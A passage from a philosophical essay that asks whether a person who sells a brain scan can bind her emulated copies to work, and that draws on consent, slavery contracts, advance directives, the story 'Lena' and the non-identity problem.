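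The no-branching rule seems worst in criminal cases. If a murderer had himself copied after the crime, nobody alive would be the murderer. Walker (2020) argues on such moral grounds in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* that a theory of identity should permit branching. He rejects Lewis's account and uses the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies. Goldwater also compares uploaded people to copies of a book in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, but he thinks this commits believers in uploading to treating a mind as an abstract object.

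Even if Walker is right about murder, it does not follow that Ana's copies must work. A copy of a murderer has the character and intentions that led to the killing, which may be enough to blame it. But blame concerns what somebody has already done, whereas the firm wants permission to do something to the copy next week. Such permission can be withdrawn, just as a patient who signed a consent form yesterday can still tell the surgeon to stop.

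Opinion surveys do not help the firm's case either. Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, told people about John, who signs a contract to work 40 hours a week. After a car crash, surgeons swap his brain with Adam's. Some respondents assigned all the hours to the man with John's body, some to the man with John's brain, and some divided them. The 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers in the study split in the same three ways as the 679 members of the public, but were more likely to hold the man with John's body to the contract.

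The answers also depended on the type of obligation. In an earlier survey from the same project, 26% of respondents made the person with the original body pay an entire fine, but only 11% made that person serve an entire prison sentence. Copying differs from a swap, which leaves one man with John's body and the other with his mind. Ana keeps both her body and her mind, while each copy has only a mind like hers, so people who think obligations stay with the body would presumably tell the firm to hold Ana to the agreement. People who think obligations stay with the mind would have to choose among Ana and her 1,000 copies, and Protzko and colleagues did not ask respondents to make that choice.

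### Can anyone agree to work with no way out?

Suppose the copy did sign. An employee who hates her job can resign and perhaps pay damages, because courts seldom force anyone to carry out a contract of personal service. A copy has no money for damages and nowhere to go. The firm runs the computer it lives on, so the copy would need the firm's permission to stop working. That makes the agreement look less like an employment contract and more like selling oneself into slavery, which philosophers have long used to test the limits of consent.

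In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We leave people free to dispose of their own lives out of respect for their liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all later use of that liberty. Respect for liberty is therefore no reason to hold him to the contract. The firm might reply that it wants only a month, and that soldiers sign up for years. But a soldier gets his freedom back, while a copy that exists only for that month will have no later chance to use its liberty.

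Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill, saying in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. But he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for anyone else. So his view would let the firm enforce the contract against Ana, but it would support enforcing it against the copy only if the firm can show that the copy is Ana.

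In his essay *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Joel Feinberg looked for a reason to refuse enforcement without overruling people for their own good. He suggested that the harm is so great, and it is so hard to be sure that someone gave up everything voluntarily, that the law might do best to presume that nobody ever does. The argument is stronger when one signature covers many workers. If a clinic makes a thousand copies of Ana without noticing that she signed under pressure from a creditor, its mistake affects all of them.

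### The Russian and his wife

Suppose Ana foresaw that her copies would want to stop, and made the firm promise not to let them. The firm might then claim it has a duty to ignore their complaints. Parfit describes a similar promise. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

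In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that revoking it would betray the young man she married, and that the man now asking cannot release her from a promise she made to somebody else. Parfit thinks this is right only if she regards her husband as a later self who has replaced the young man. Other cases can be explained without the idea of a later self. A smoker may ask a friend never to give him cigarettes, and Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Their later pleas do not count because addiction or extraordinary temptation has clouded their judgement. Most of us think that a person whose judgement is clear can release anyone who has made him a promise.

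A copy that has grown sick of checking leases still has sound judgement, unlike Odysseus when he heard the Sirens. If the work is so stressful that the copy can no longer think clearly, the firm has a reason to stop the work. Odysseus also had himself tied up for his own sake, and his crew made no money from it, whereas the firm profits from the copy's work.

The firm can therefore keep its promise to Ana despite the copy's clear-headed refusal only if it treats the copy as a different self from the woman who signed. But that undermines its claim to the copy's labour, because Parfit also thinks it plausible that, in making a promise, I "can only bind my present self". Someone who says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" is trying to commit others. If the copy is another self, Ana had no right to promise its labour.

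Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, makes the same objection to Parfit's own example. If one self cannot bind another, the young Russian had no right to sign away land his later self would inherit. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife as well, perhaps so much that her promise no longer bound her. Her marriage vows might have lapsed too, and then she would not be the wife whose consent the document requires. Beck also points out that the husband kept many of his old memories and projects, so he might keep some of his right to release her from the promise.

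The firm can still say that the copy is the same self as Ana and must therefore keep its own promise to work. But then the copy, just like Ana, can release the firm from its promise to ignore the copy's pleas. If the firm kept ignoring them after that, it would be insisting on a contract it could waive at any time, rather than carrying out Ana's wishes despite a passing weakness.

Parfit's view that connectedness comes in degrees helps the firm with short-lived copies. A ten-day-old copy is about as closely connected to the woman who signed as Ana herself is ten days later. The view helps less with long runs, because Parfit says it makes it more plausible that only short-term promises carry moral weight. A copy running at a hundred times normal speed would live through thirty years in less than four months. A firm that wanted the promise to keep its moral weight would therefore have an incentive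 to reset its copies often.

### Advance directives

Doctors already face a version of this problem. An *advance directive* is a document in which a competent person states how doctors should treat her if she loses the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagined that while she was well, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness. Should her doctors now withhold antibiotics she needs to survive?

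Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished Margo's day-to-day pleasures from her *critical interests*, her convictions about what would make her life as a whole good. He argued that she can no longer form or revise such convictions, so her earlier decision stands. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the doctors are treating a living patient who enjoys her days, and that people who sign directives often know little about what their later lives will be like.

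Allen Buchanan's *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988) addresses the worry that severe dementia leaves a different person, over whom the signer of an advance directive would have no authority. Buchanan answers that remaining the same person takes rather little psychological continuity. A patient who has lost even that much is probably no longer a person at all, so the directive does not impose one person's will on another.

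These arguments give the firm little support. Dworkin lets Margo's earlier decision stand because she can no longer make a new one, but a copy can reconsider as well as Ana can. Buchanan defends directives by denying that there is a second person for them to wrong, but if a copy is someone other than Ana, it is plainly a person, with legal training and opinions about its situation. Dresser's point about ignorance applies in full, since Ana has never experienced being software with a month to live.

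Directives also have a different purpose from Ana's contract. Margo signs for her own sake, to keep her life in line with her values, and a hospital that follows her instructions does not profit from her labour. Ana's contract burdens the copy so that Ana gets a million dollars and the firm gets cheap legal work. The copy may be glad for Ana's household, but neither side of the debate about Margo would defend a directive that sent a patient out to work for her relatives.

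### Ana's side of the bargain

After the scan, 1,001 people remember agreeing, but only one of them has been paid the $1,000,000. If Ana regards herself as equally likely to be any of them, her expected pay is $1,000,000 ÷ 1,001, or about $999, which is less than many lawyers earn in a week. In return, she accepts a 99.9% chance of working for a month and then ceasing to exist.

Ana is uncertain about what will happen to her, even though she knows exactly what will happen to everybody. Sider defends this kind of uncertainty by imagining people who repeatedly enter a chamber and split in two, with one successor waking in a red room and the other in a blue room. After many splits, a typical person remembers waking in a red room about half the time, so she would reasonably expect red with a probability of 50%. Sider thinks she may take this attitude but doesn't have to. She could instead take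 an impersonal view, on which both things will happen and nothing is uncertain. Someone who prefers the impersonal view can still use the $999 by treating it as the average payment to the people who remember signing.

Sider's veterans learn from experience because both successors live to enter the chamber again. The firm deletes its copies, so everyone who comes back to the clinic for a second scan remembers only walking out with the money. Ana could be scanned ten times and remember waking up as the original every time, and each of the next thousand copies would have those same memories.

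The price Ana should ask depends heavily on who she expects to be after the scan. Suppose she would want $10,000 for a month of drafting, leaving aside the deletion at the end. If she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, she should ask for $10 million. If she expects to be only the original, she gives up only an afternoon and some privacy, and she might do it for a few thousand dollars. The firm therefore gains if Ana believes when she signs that the copies will be other people, and the copies believe when they wake that they signed, but it cannot fairly rely on both beliefs.

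If Ana expects to be only the original, she is contracting on behalf of a thousand other people. Nekhaev's critique of Walker, *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023), proposes using agency law to hold a duplicate responsible without claiming that it is the person who committed the act. But an agent normally needs people's authority to sign a contract for them, and Ana's copies could not have given her theirs because they did not exist when she signed.

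Founders sometimes sign contracts for a company they have not yet formed. As a general rule, the company owes nothing under such a contract unless it adopts the contract once formed, and the founders may be liable if it never does. If copies were treated the same way, each could accept or refuse the work when it woke up, and Ana would have to refund the firm for every refusal. A copy's agreement on waking would also be problematic, because the firm controls the conditions in which the copy decides.

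### What Ana would need to know

Feygin and colleagues take the Human Genome Project as their model for consent to a scan. Its organizers could not guarantee that donors would stay anonymous, and donors could not later remove their DNA from the public database. A brain scan would expose much more, because the emulation and at least some of the staff would have access to the donor's secrets and memories, and to whatever her family and friends had confided in her. Feygin and colleagues therefore suggest asking close relatives for consent as well. Ana's scan would also expose her clients' secrets, which she has a professional duty to keep.

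Volunteers would also have to understand that they might regret the decision and be unable to undo it, because ethical rules could forbid switching off a running emulation. Feygin and colleagues would accept nobody under 21. They would also exclude members of the research team and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They want the finalists to live with the researchers for as long as the budget allows, so that people with doubts have time to withdraw. They admit that no consent form could list every risk, since nobody knows what later researchers will do with the results.

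Feygin and colleagues have in mind a research project that would scan a manageable number of volunteers and monitor the resulting emulations for life. A firm that meant to run a thousand copies for profit would have to tell Ana a good deal more:

- how many copies it may start, for how long and at what speed, and whether it may copy the copies;
- what work they will do, and whether it may later give them other work;
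- whether it may reset or edit them, and what happens to them at the end;
- who gets the scan if the firm sells it or goes bankrupt;
- whether a copy can refuse, complain to an outsider or contact her family;
- that she may reasonably expect to wake up as one of the workers, and what her fee comes to if she does.

An open-ended clause such as "any lawful purpose" would not be enough, because it includes uses that nobody has thought of yet. Ana cannot weigh those against a million dollars the way she can weigh a month of contract work.

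Even perfect disclosure would inform only Ana, not her copy. If the copy can feel and object, it is a participant in the research. Feygin and colleagues instead treat it as "identifiable human data" when they suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's code of research ethics, would arguably cover experiments on it. The declaration tells physicians to respect the dissent even of participants who cannot give consent, and a copy of Ana would be fully capable of giving it.

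The clinic also could not tell its first customer what the month is like for a copy. The best witness would be a copy that had just finished its month, but to get that testimony, the firm would first have to start a copy of someone who had signed without it.

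## What if the original never agreed, or withdraws agreement?

Suppose Ana had her brain scanned for medical reasons and never signed anything about work. A technician at the clinic sells the file to a firm, which starts a thousand copies and puts them to work drafting contracts. Ana finds out a year later, when she reads a stranger's lease and recognizes a clause she invented.

The firm has wronged both Ana and the copies, and either wrong could occur without the other. If the firm had used the stolen scan to give one copy a pleasant retirement in a simulated village, the copy might have little to complain about, but Ana could still object. If Ana had willingly sold the scan and the firm had then held the copies against their will, the copies would have the stronger complaint.

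### What Ana loses

Ana's most obvious loss is her privacy. A rival law firm that got hold of the scan could obtain confidential information without threatening anyone. It could start a copy in a simulation of Ana's office, have a simulated colleague ask how much her client would settle for, and reset the copy whenever it became suspicious. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let someone find a mind's psychological weaknesses by experiment. The original would presumably share most of those weaknesses. A swindler could try different approaches on copies of Ana until one copy handed over its savings, then use the same approach on Ana.

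Ana also loses control of skills that took her decades to acquire. Competition alone doesn't wrong her, since a student who learned to draft just as well by reading her published contracts could fairly take her clients. But the student would have to do the learning, while the firm took the results of Ana's learning from her head, along with the rest of her mind.

The theft also took away Ana's sole claim to her own life. Before it, only she remembered marrying her husband. It is hard to say how much that is worth. Identical twins do not wrong each other by being alike, and nobody has a right to be unlike everyone else, but a copy has Ana's memories and a twin would not. Being the only person with one's memories seems similar to privacy, in that a person may give it up but others may not take it from her.

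### Is stealing a mind kidnapping?

Bostrom and Shulman say that with digital minds, software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". This seems right from the copy's point of view, because it wakes in a stranger's power and cannot leave, and nobody who cares about it knows where it is. Bostrom and Shulman add that a holder could imprison or mistreat minds inside a computer without anyone seeing, so such minds may need something like child protective services.

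The comparison with kidnapping works less well for the theft of the file. A thief who leaves the scan in a drawer has violated Ana's privacy and created a serious risk, but he has not kidnapped anyone, because a scan experiences nothing. He kidnaps someone when he starts a copy. If the law punished stealing the file and starting a copy equally, a thief who already had the file would have less reason not to start one.

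People also usually notice a kidnapping. If someone abducted Ana, she would miss a hearing and her husband would call the police. If someone runs a stolen copy of her, Ana goes to work as usual and nobody looks for the copy. If the police do find the copy, they can't just take it home, because Ana lives there. It would need a computer to run on and some way to pay for that computer.

The comparison is also a problem for firms that pay for their scans. The victim of ordinary software piracy is the owner, so buying a licence puts things right, but a kidnapper cannot put things right by paying someone other than his captive. If a copy in a pirate's data centre is a kidnap victim, a copy in the same situation at a licensed firm seems to be one too. The licensed firm has Ana's signature, but it is doubtful that her signature binds the copy. Bostrom and Shulman accept much of this, since they think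 nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give it.

Piracy can also hurt copies that were not pirated. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies might earn its living from its skills. If a pirate sold the same skills for almost nothing, copies working voluntarily for pay could lose their income.

### How someone could steal a mind

Secretly scanning a living person would be difficult. Today's methods need a dead brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, says that preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain would take months. Unless somebody invents a harmless scanner, a thief would have to murder the person first. Copying an existing scan would be much easier.

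But running an emulation would be expensive. The same post gives a rough estimate that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running at up to five times human speed. Even at top speed, one month of experience would cost about $3 million to $12 million. The firm in the original example paid Ana $1,000 per month of work. At those prices, nobody would steal Ana to draft leases, though somebody might do it to learn a client's secrets.

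The calculation changes if the thief can also steal computing time. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, connect much of the risk of catastrophe to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but is more likely to destabilize relations between states if that time is easy to steal. Bostrom and Shulman suggest one reason. An attacker who replaces digital workers and leaves the hardware intact captures a working economy, whereas an invader who massacres a human population destroys the economy he wanted. On a smaller scale, a criminal who had broken into other people's data centres could run a stolen scan at the owners' expense.

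Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation with open methods and open-source software. They think openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Their recommendation covers the technology and does not require anyone to publish Ana's scan. But if the software were freely available, someone who stole her scan would not also have to steal the software to run it.

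They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Expensive hardware would protect Ana for a while, but a thief who could not afford to run her scan could keep it for thirty years, and it would not expire like a stolen credit card. Even if she had changed her passwords by then, the scan would still contain what she did and felt before it was made.

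Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers, in order to find hidden copies. They suggest that a digital mind could inspect everything, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. That would protect the owner's privacy, but if the inspector were a copy of a human, someone would have to ask whether it had agreed to the job and to losing those memories. Bostrom and Shulman also admit that cryptography could make some activity easier to hide.

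### "Lena"

The short story *Lena* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, explores most of these problems. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes it as written in the tone of a Wikipedia article that traces one brain scan from 2031 until after the 22nd century.

In the story, a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo lets researchers scan his living brain, producing the first scan that runs without quickly crashing. For years, other laboratories get copies only with permission from him or, later, from an organization he founds to manage the rights. Then in 2049 he learns that people have been sharing the scan and experimenting on it without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how anyone uses it. The scan becomes the most widely copied human mind in the world. Acevedo calls being uploaded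 the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. Long after he dies in 2073, between 6.5 and 10 million copies are running at any moment, and the copies have lived more than 152 billion years in total.

Acevedo's scan is popular because he sat for it before anybody understood what could happen to an upload. Most people scanned later wake in terror, but he wakes up cheerful and curious about which experiment he is in. Readers quote some of the details in stickynotememo's *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a Hacker News discussion. The operators give each copy a false date, chosen to make it cooperate better. They avoid revealing that the original Acevedo is dead, because the news makes copies withdraw. The copies hesitantly accept dull jobs such as operating warehouse robots, but they revolt much sooner than scans made specifically for that work.

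Acevedo consented to the scan, and the first copies woke up wanting to take part in the research, as he had. A copy started a century later is just as keen, because it comes from the same file. But the research it wants to help with is that of the 2030s, and the operators have to lie to keep it working on anything else. The copy also does not share Acevedo's later regret, because he changed his mind over things he learned after the scan, which no copy knows unless somebody tells it.

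In January 2022 qntm published an essay called *"Lena" isn't about uploading*, complaining that readers were discussing whether an upload would be human or have rights, when the story is about appetites that people already have. qntm imagines a business in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API". (An API is an interface that lets one program make requests of another.) The business no longer has to think about pensions, parental leave or lunch breaks. qntm compares this to the gig economy, in which Uber drivers work for an algorithm and the algorithm works for executives.

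Some readers admitted that they had missed this. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion, one commenter wrote, "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." Mercator accepts that qntm was writing about dehumanization and automation, but also compares the scan with generative AI models. In the discussion that stickynotememo started, a reader warns against taking the technology literally, because the operators secure each copy's cooperation every time they start it, when they could do so once and save the result. So *Lena* is not evidence of how emulation would really work. The same reader observes that even badly treated warehouse workers can walk out, protest or smash the equipment. An emulated worker could do none of those things, so its situation is worse than the one the story satirizes.

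The title refers to a real woman, Lena Forsén, who modelled for *Playboy* in 1972. Engineers adopted her photograph as a standard test image without asking her. A commenter in *I am just a science fiction writer* notes that they later kept using it against her explicit wishes, and another was reminded of Henrietta Lacks, whose cells laboratories grew without her agreement. In 2024 the IEEE Computer Society, which publishes many of the field's journals, stopped accepting papers that use the photograph. Nobody could delete it from every hard drive, but doing so would harm no one, whereas a running copy of a person might wish to continue.

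### When Ana changes her mind

Now suppose Ana did sign, and the firm starts her thousand copies in batches. She later regrets the agreement and withdraws her consent. By then, 400 copies have finished and the firm has deleted them, another 100 are ten days into their month, and the remaining 500 have not started. What should happen to the scan and to the 100 running copies?

Deleting all 100 copies would give Ana the most complete protection, but her regret is a poor reason to delete a copy who objects, even if deleting a copy is less bad than killing a person. The copies may want to live, and they did not change their minds just because Ana did. Research participants who withdraw can often ask the laboratory to destroy their samples, but a blood sample, unlike a copy, cannot want to survive.

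Deleting a copy might sometimes be a kindness. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights and yet have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. Acevedo's copies might well ask for deletion if someone told them the truth. But in those cases the reason to delete a copy is its own misery or request, and that reason would be just as good if the original were happy with the arrangement.

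Another rule is to start no more copies, and fertility law has a similar one. Natallie Evans and her partner froze six embryos, and after they separated he withdrew his consent. British law allowed him to do that at any time before a clinic placed them in the womb, and in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the law, although Evans wanted to have the children. Nobody thinks he could have withdrawn his consent to a child who had already been born. Ana could have the scan erased and prevent the next 500 copies from starting. People who believe that embryos have full moral status will dislike the comparison, but they need not object to erasing a scan, which ends nobody's life because the woman whose mind it records is still alive.

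The rule would need careful wording, or the firm could erase the scan and duplicate one of the running copies instead. The firm could also reset a copy to its first morning, which is much the same as deleting that copy and starting another from the scan. If the firm paused a copy on its tenth day, the rule should treat it like a running copy rather than stored data like the scan, because it has lived ten days of its own life and could resume.

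Even a well-worded ban on new copies leaves the existing 100 working under an agreement that Ana has cancelled. Any authority her signature gave the firm over them is gone. The firm would then need each copy's own agreement, and would have to let go any copy that did not agree.

That leads to a third rule, to free the running copies. The firm would tell them the truth, stop making them work, and let each one decide whether to keep running, pause or end. The difficulty is who would pay to run them. At the forum post's prices, running 100 copies would cost $2 million to $8 million an hour. A firm could profit from Ana's month of drafting only if copies were far cheaper than that, and at such prices it could also afford to support them for a while.

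Storage is a cheaper alternative for a copy that is willing to wait. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers save the final states of their most advanced AI systems, in case somebody can later revive them and give them better lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this might be reasonable. Ana might object that every saved copy gives thieves another chance to steal her secrets. Sandberg asked whether to "pull the plug" on an emulation or store it indefinitely, and storage is plainly better for a copy that wants to go on.

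Ana might also worry that a freed copy could telephone her husband or sell the story of her marriage. But courts don't need to erase anyone's memory to forbid divorced people from publishing each other's secrets. A copy also has as much reason as Ana to keep her clients' secrets.

Each rule creates some bad incentives. If Ana could have every copy deleted, the copies would depend on her goodwill and might hide anything that could make her regret the deal. If withdrawal freed them, she might put up with a bad contract to avoid meeting 100 women who share her memories. A blackmailer could threaten to start a million stolen copies and leave her and the public to deal with them. An obsessive admirer who stole the scan to bring more Anas into the world would get his wish if the police freed them. The obvious answer is to punish the blackmailer or the admirer severely rather than the copies, who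 did nothing wrong.

It seems best to erase the scan, ban new copies and free the ones already running. Ana can then decide whether more copies of her are made, but not when an existing one must end. This would work with a firm that obeys the law, but it would not help much against a thief who has a copy of the scan, because Ana could not tell whether he had erased it.

### Scans of the dead

A dead person cannot withdraw consent. Some people already pay organizations such as Alcor to preserve their brains or bodies in the hope of revival.

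Imagine that Tomas signs a contract asking a company to preserve his brain and revive him "by any suitable means". Fifty years after his death, the company goes bankrupt. The buyer of its assets scans the brain, starts a copy and bills the copy for the storage, scan and computing. The copy must work off the debt by driving warehouse robots.

Tomas agreed to revival, but he did so for his own sake. The phrase "any suitable means" covers only how the company may revive him, not what he must do afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation could let a person survive, much as he might wake from a coma. A hospital may bill a patient who wakes from a coma, but it may not hold him and make him work until he has paid. Tomas might rather drive robots than stay dead, which would be a reason to offer him the job, but the buyer never gave him a choice.

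In Tomas's case, the two wrongs may be the same wrong. Ana was at home while her copies worked, but Tomas is dead. If the buyer starts a single copy of him, the usual psychological theories of identity imply that the copy is Tomas, so the man doing the work is the one who never agreed to it. He can also now refuse, which he couldn't do while dead. The buyer should give him control of the scan and ask his permission before starting another copy. If the buyer starts a hundred copies at once, none has a better claim to that control than the others, which is a good reason to start only one.

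Other people will have agreed to nothing. Suppose a hospital keeps a woman's brain for research, and after her death her son sells a scan of it. Some philosophers deny that anyone can harm the dead, because nobody is left to suffer the harm. Bostrom and Shulman think there is at least a case that the dead can benefit, for example when others carry out their wishes or even build more or less accurate replicas of them. If so, building a replica of a woman who would have hated the idea could presumably also wrong her.

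The son's buyer gains little by denying that the dead can be harmed, because even if nobody can wrong the woman who died, the copy will wake up with her opinions, including any horror of being copied. The buyer can't ask the copy for permission without starting it, so only something the woman said or wrote while alive could give permission in advance. If she left no instructions, the buyer has a reason to wait, since a well-preserved brain might keep for decades and she could still be revived if evidence of her wishes turned up. A person revived against her wishes cannot get back the peace she expected, though she can at least ask to be switched off.

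Relatives may have better motives than a buyer. A widower might want his wife back without intending to put her to work. But he would be deciding for her, and he might expect her to be pleased even though she had woken in a simulated room to find her body gone and her husband now eighty.

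## Does giving a copy a life excuse making it work?

The firm has another defence, which does not depend on anyone's signature. It started Ana's copies because it had contracts to draft. Without that work it would have left the scan in storage, and none of the thousand copies would ever have woken. The firm can argue that if a copy's month is worth living, the copy has received something good and has no complaint.

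Written out in steps, this *non-identity defence* looks like this:

1. Without the work, the firm would never have started this copy.
2. The copy's life, counting the work and the way it ends, is worth living.
3. So the firm has not made the copy worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than she would otherwise have been.
5. So the firm has not wronged the copy.

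A firm that makes its copies miserable cannot use this defence, because the second step is then false. But that step sets a low standard, since a month can be dull, lonely and unfair and still be better than nothing. The defence also has to rest on the month alone, because if the copy is a new being, Ana's happy childhood happened to Ana, and the firm cannot count it as something it gave the copy.

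### The child in the contract

The best-known form of the reasoning behind this defence is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. One of his examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Most people would advise her to wait several years, for the child's sake. But if she waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she has now could not have been born years later, so if his life is worth living, her decision was not bad for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to an idea that most people find obvious, which Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". If nobody is worse off, it is hard to say what the girl did wrong.

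The same reasoning applies to whole societies. A policy of using up natural resources would lower the quality of life two centuries from now, but it would also change who has children with whom, and when. The people who inherit the damage would owe their existence to the policy. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

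In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) credited Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with discovering this argument independently. He added a case that makes its conclusion much harder to accept. A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. They sign a binding contract and do so. Had they refused, they would have had no child, or a different one conceived at another moment. The slave suffers, but his life is worth living. In the version in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the couple want the money for a yacht, the master is fairly enlightened, and the grown child would say, if asked, that he does not wish he had never been born.

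Everyone in the story comes out ahead, including the child, yet Kavka called the couple's conduct "outrageous" and most readers agree. They object that the couple had no right to sell the child's freedom. Showing these readers that his good days outweigh his bad ones does not change their verdict, because they did not reach it by weighing the two.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that the couple did no wrong. He thinks our intuition misleads us because people with bad lives have usually been made worse off by somebody, so we see a victim out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers who have read Parfit distinguish having a bad life from being made worse off, and still think such choices are wrong. That is a fair reply, though it shows that the intuition persists without explaining why.

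### What the couple did wrong

On most explanations, the fourth step is false because an act can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. Kavka proposed extending Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to forbid creating them merely as means. The couple did this by bringing a person into existence as goods for sale. Kavka also suggested that giving a child a restricted life may wrong the child even when it does not harm him.

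Bradley and Saad say something similar about the company that builds their imaginary emulation, Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, with no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her sake. It can also foresee the harms she will suffer, and knows that most of them will not be for her benefit. Parents have often wanted children to help on the farm or to look after them in old age, as a defender of the firm might point out, but those parents usually wanted other things for their children too. Because Kavka's standard includes the word "merely", the firm could meet it by treating a copy as someone with plans of her own. But a firm that starts a copy for a month's drafting and then deletes it does not seem to be treating it that way.

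James Woodward's explanation appeals to rights. Suppose a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. In the same way, everyone has a right not to be a slave, and the couple knowingly arranged for their child's right to be violated. It is still a violation even though the child benefits from being alive.

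Parfit doubted that an act can violate someone's rights in any important way if that person does not regret it. He suggested treating a child who is glad to exist as having waived the right, much as a surgeon assumes that an unconscious patient would agree to urgent heart surgery. David Velleman replied that the child does not give up his birthright by being glad to exist. There is a simpler reply for copies, because the firm can ask a copy one minute after starting it. Surgeons presume consent because they cannot ask, and the patient can go home when she wakes up. A presumed waiver might cover the copy's first minute, but after that the copy can say for itself whether it waives anything.

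An objection based on rights may also apply to too many cases. Suppose a couple are slaves with no means of escape, and know that any child of theirs will be a slave. Having a child would expose it to the same violation of its rights, but few people would condemn them. One answer is that the enslaved couple, unlike Kavka's couple, did not exploit their child. The firm is like Kavka's couple, since it creates the copy and collects the profit.

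Parents have rights too, including some freedom to decide whether to have children, and Ingmar Persson has worried that these could conflict with the rights of the child. Bradley and Saad observe that raising children is an important part of many people's lives. A firm has no life for Emma to enrich, so its claim to such freedom is much weaker.

Elizabeth Harman explains the wrong by changing the definition of harm. On the usual definition, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been. For Harman, an act harms someone if it causes her pain, disease, disability or death, whatever else it brings. She argues that the benefit of existing does not justify such a harm if the parents could have given some child similar benefits without it. Even her opponents have to count the slave's suffering, because otherwise they could not tell whether his life was worth living.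 They object that her list has no obvious end, and that it blurs the difference between a surgeon who opens a chest to save a life and an attacker who does it for no reason. But the firm's case is not hard to classify, because the firm could give a copy much the same month with shorter hours.

Seana Shiffrin argues that we may harm someone without her consent to save her from a greater harm, but not merely to give her a benefit. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present and it hits you on the head, he has harmed you, even if the gold is worth far more to you than avoiding the injury. Rescuers may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, but not to give her an excellent memory, even though she might well think the trade worthwhile. Existence is a mere benefit in this sense, because nobody suffers from not being created. On this view, a person who creates someone imposes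 burdens on her without her consent and without the excuse of saving her from something worse.

One obvious objection is that all parents do this. Nobody agrees to be born and every life contains pain, yet most of us think that having children is usually permissible. Shiffrin accepts that her argument makes procreation more morally risky than people suppose, but she does not conclude that it is always wrong. The firm could say that it has done nothing worse than the average parent, and it has arguably done better, because a copy begins as a competent adult and is spared years of dependence.

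But the comparison with parents hurts the firm's case as much as it helps. Parents have to look after their children or find someone who will, and they raise them to leave, whereas the firm plans to look after the copy only while it is useful and never to let it leave. Bradley and Saad stress that one can accept everything they list as wrong with Emma's creation without objecting to ordinary parenthood. Bonnie Steinbock's view of procreation also counts against the firm. She thinks parents wrong a child by having it if its life has no reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. A copy of Ana can enjoy drafting a clause well, but it cannot build much of a relationship in a month, and the firm keeps it away from the relationships it remembers.

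On some theories, a choice can be wrong even if it has no victim. According to total utilitarianism, a choice is wrong if another would have produced more wellbeing, whoever got it. This easily explains why the fourteen-year-old should wait. But if the firm could either start Ana's copies or leave its computers idle, a thousand mildly pleasant months would count in favour of starting them. With enough computers, the theory could imply that an enormous number of barely worthwhile months would be better than a smaller number of excellent lives. Parfit called the general form of this result the *repugnant conclusion*, and most philosophers still treat it as a problem for the theory.

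### Could the same copy have had better terms?

The fourteen-year-old could not have given her son an older mother, since waiting would have produced somebody else. But a firm with a scan could start the same copy, from the same file, on the same computer and at the same moment, and tell it that it may stop whenever it likes. If the copy would never have existed on better terms, the reason is the firm's budget.

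Defenders of the non-identity argument disagree about whether this matters. Boonin confines his conclusion to people who could not have had a better start in life. David Heyd at times suggests a broader view, that parents do a child no wrong as long as they also had the option of not creating it. On that view, parents who could easily have given their child a good life could choose to give that same child a poor one, and he would have no complaint against them, which is very hard to believe. On Boonin's narrower view, the firm loses its defence whenever it could have afforded to treat the copy better. If decent hours or a right to stop would have made the project unaffordable, the firm is closer to Kavka's couple, but it would have to show this with figures.

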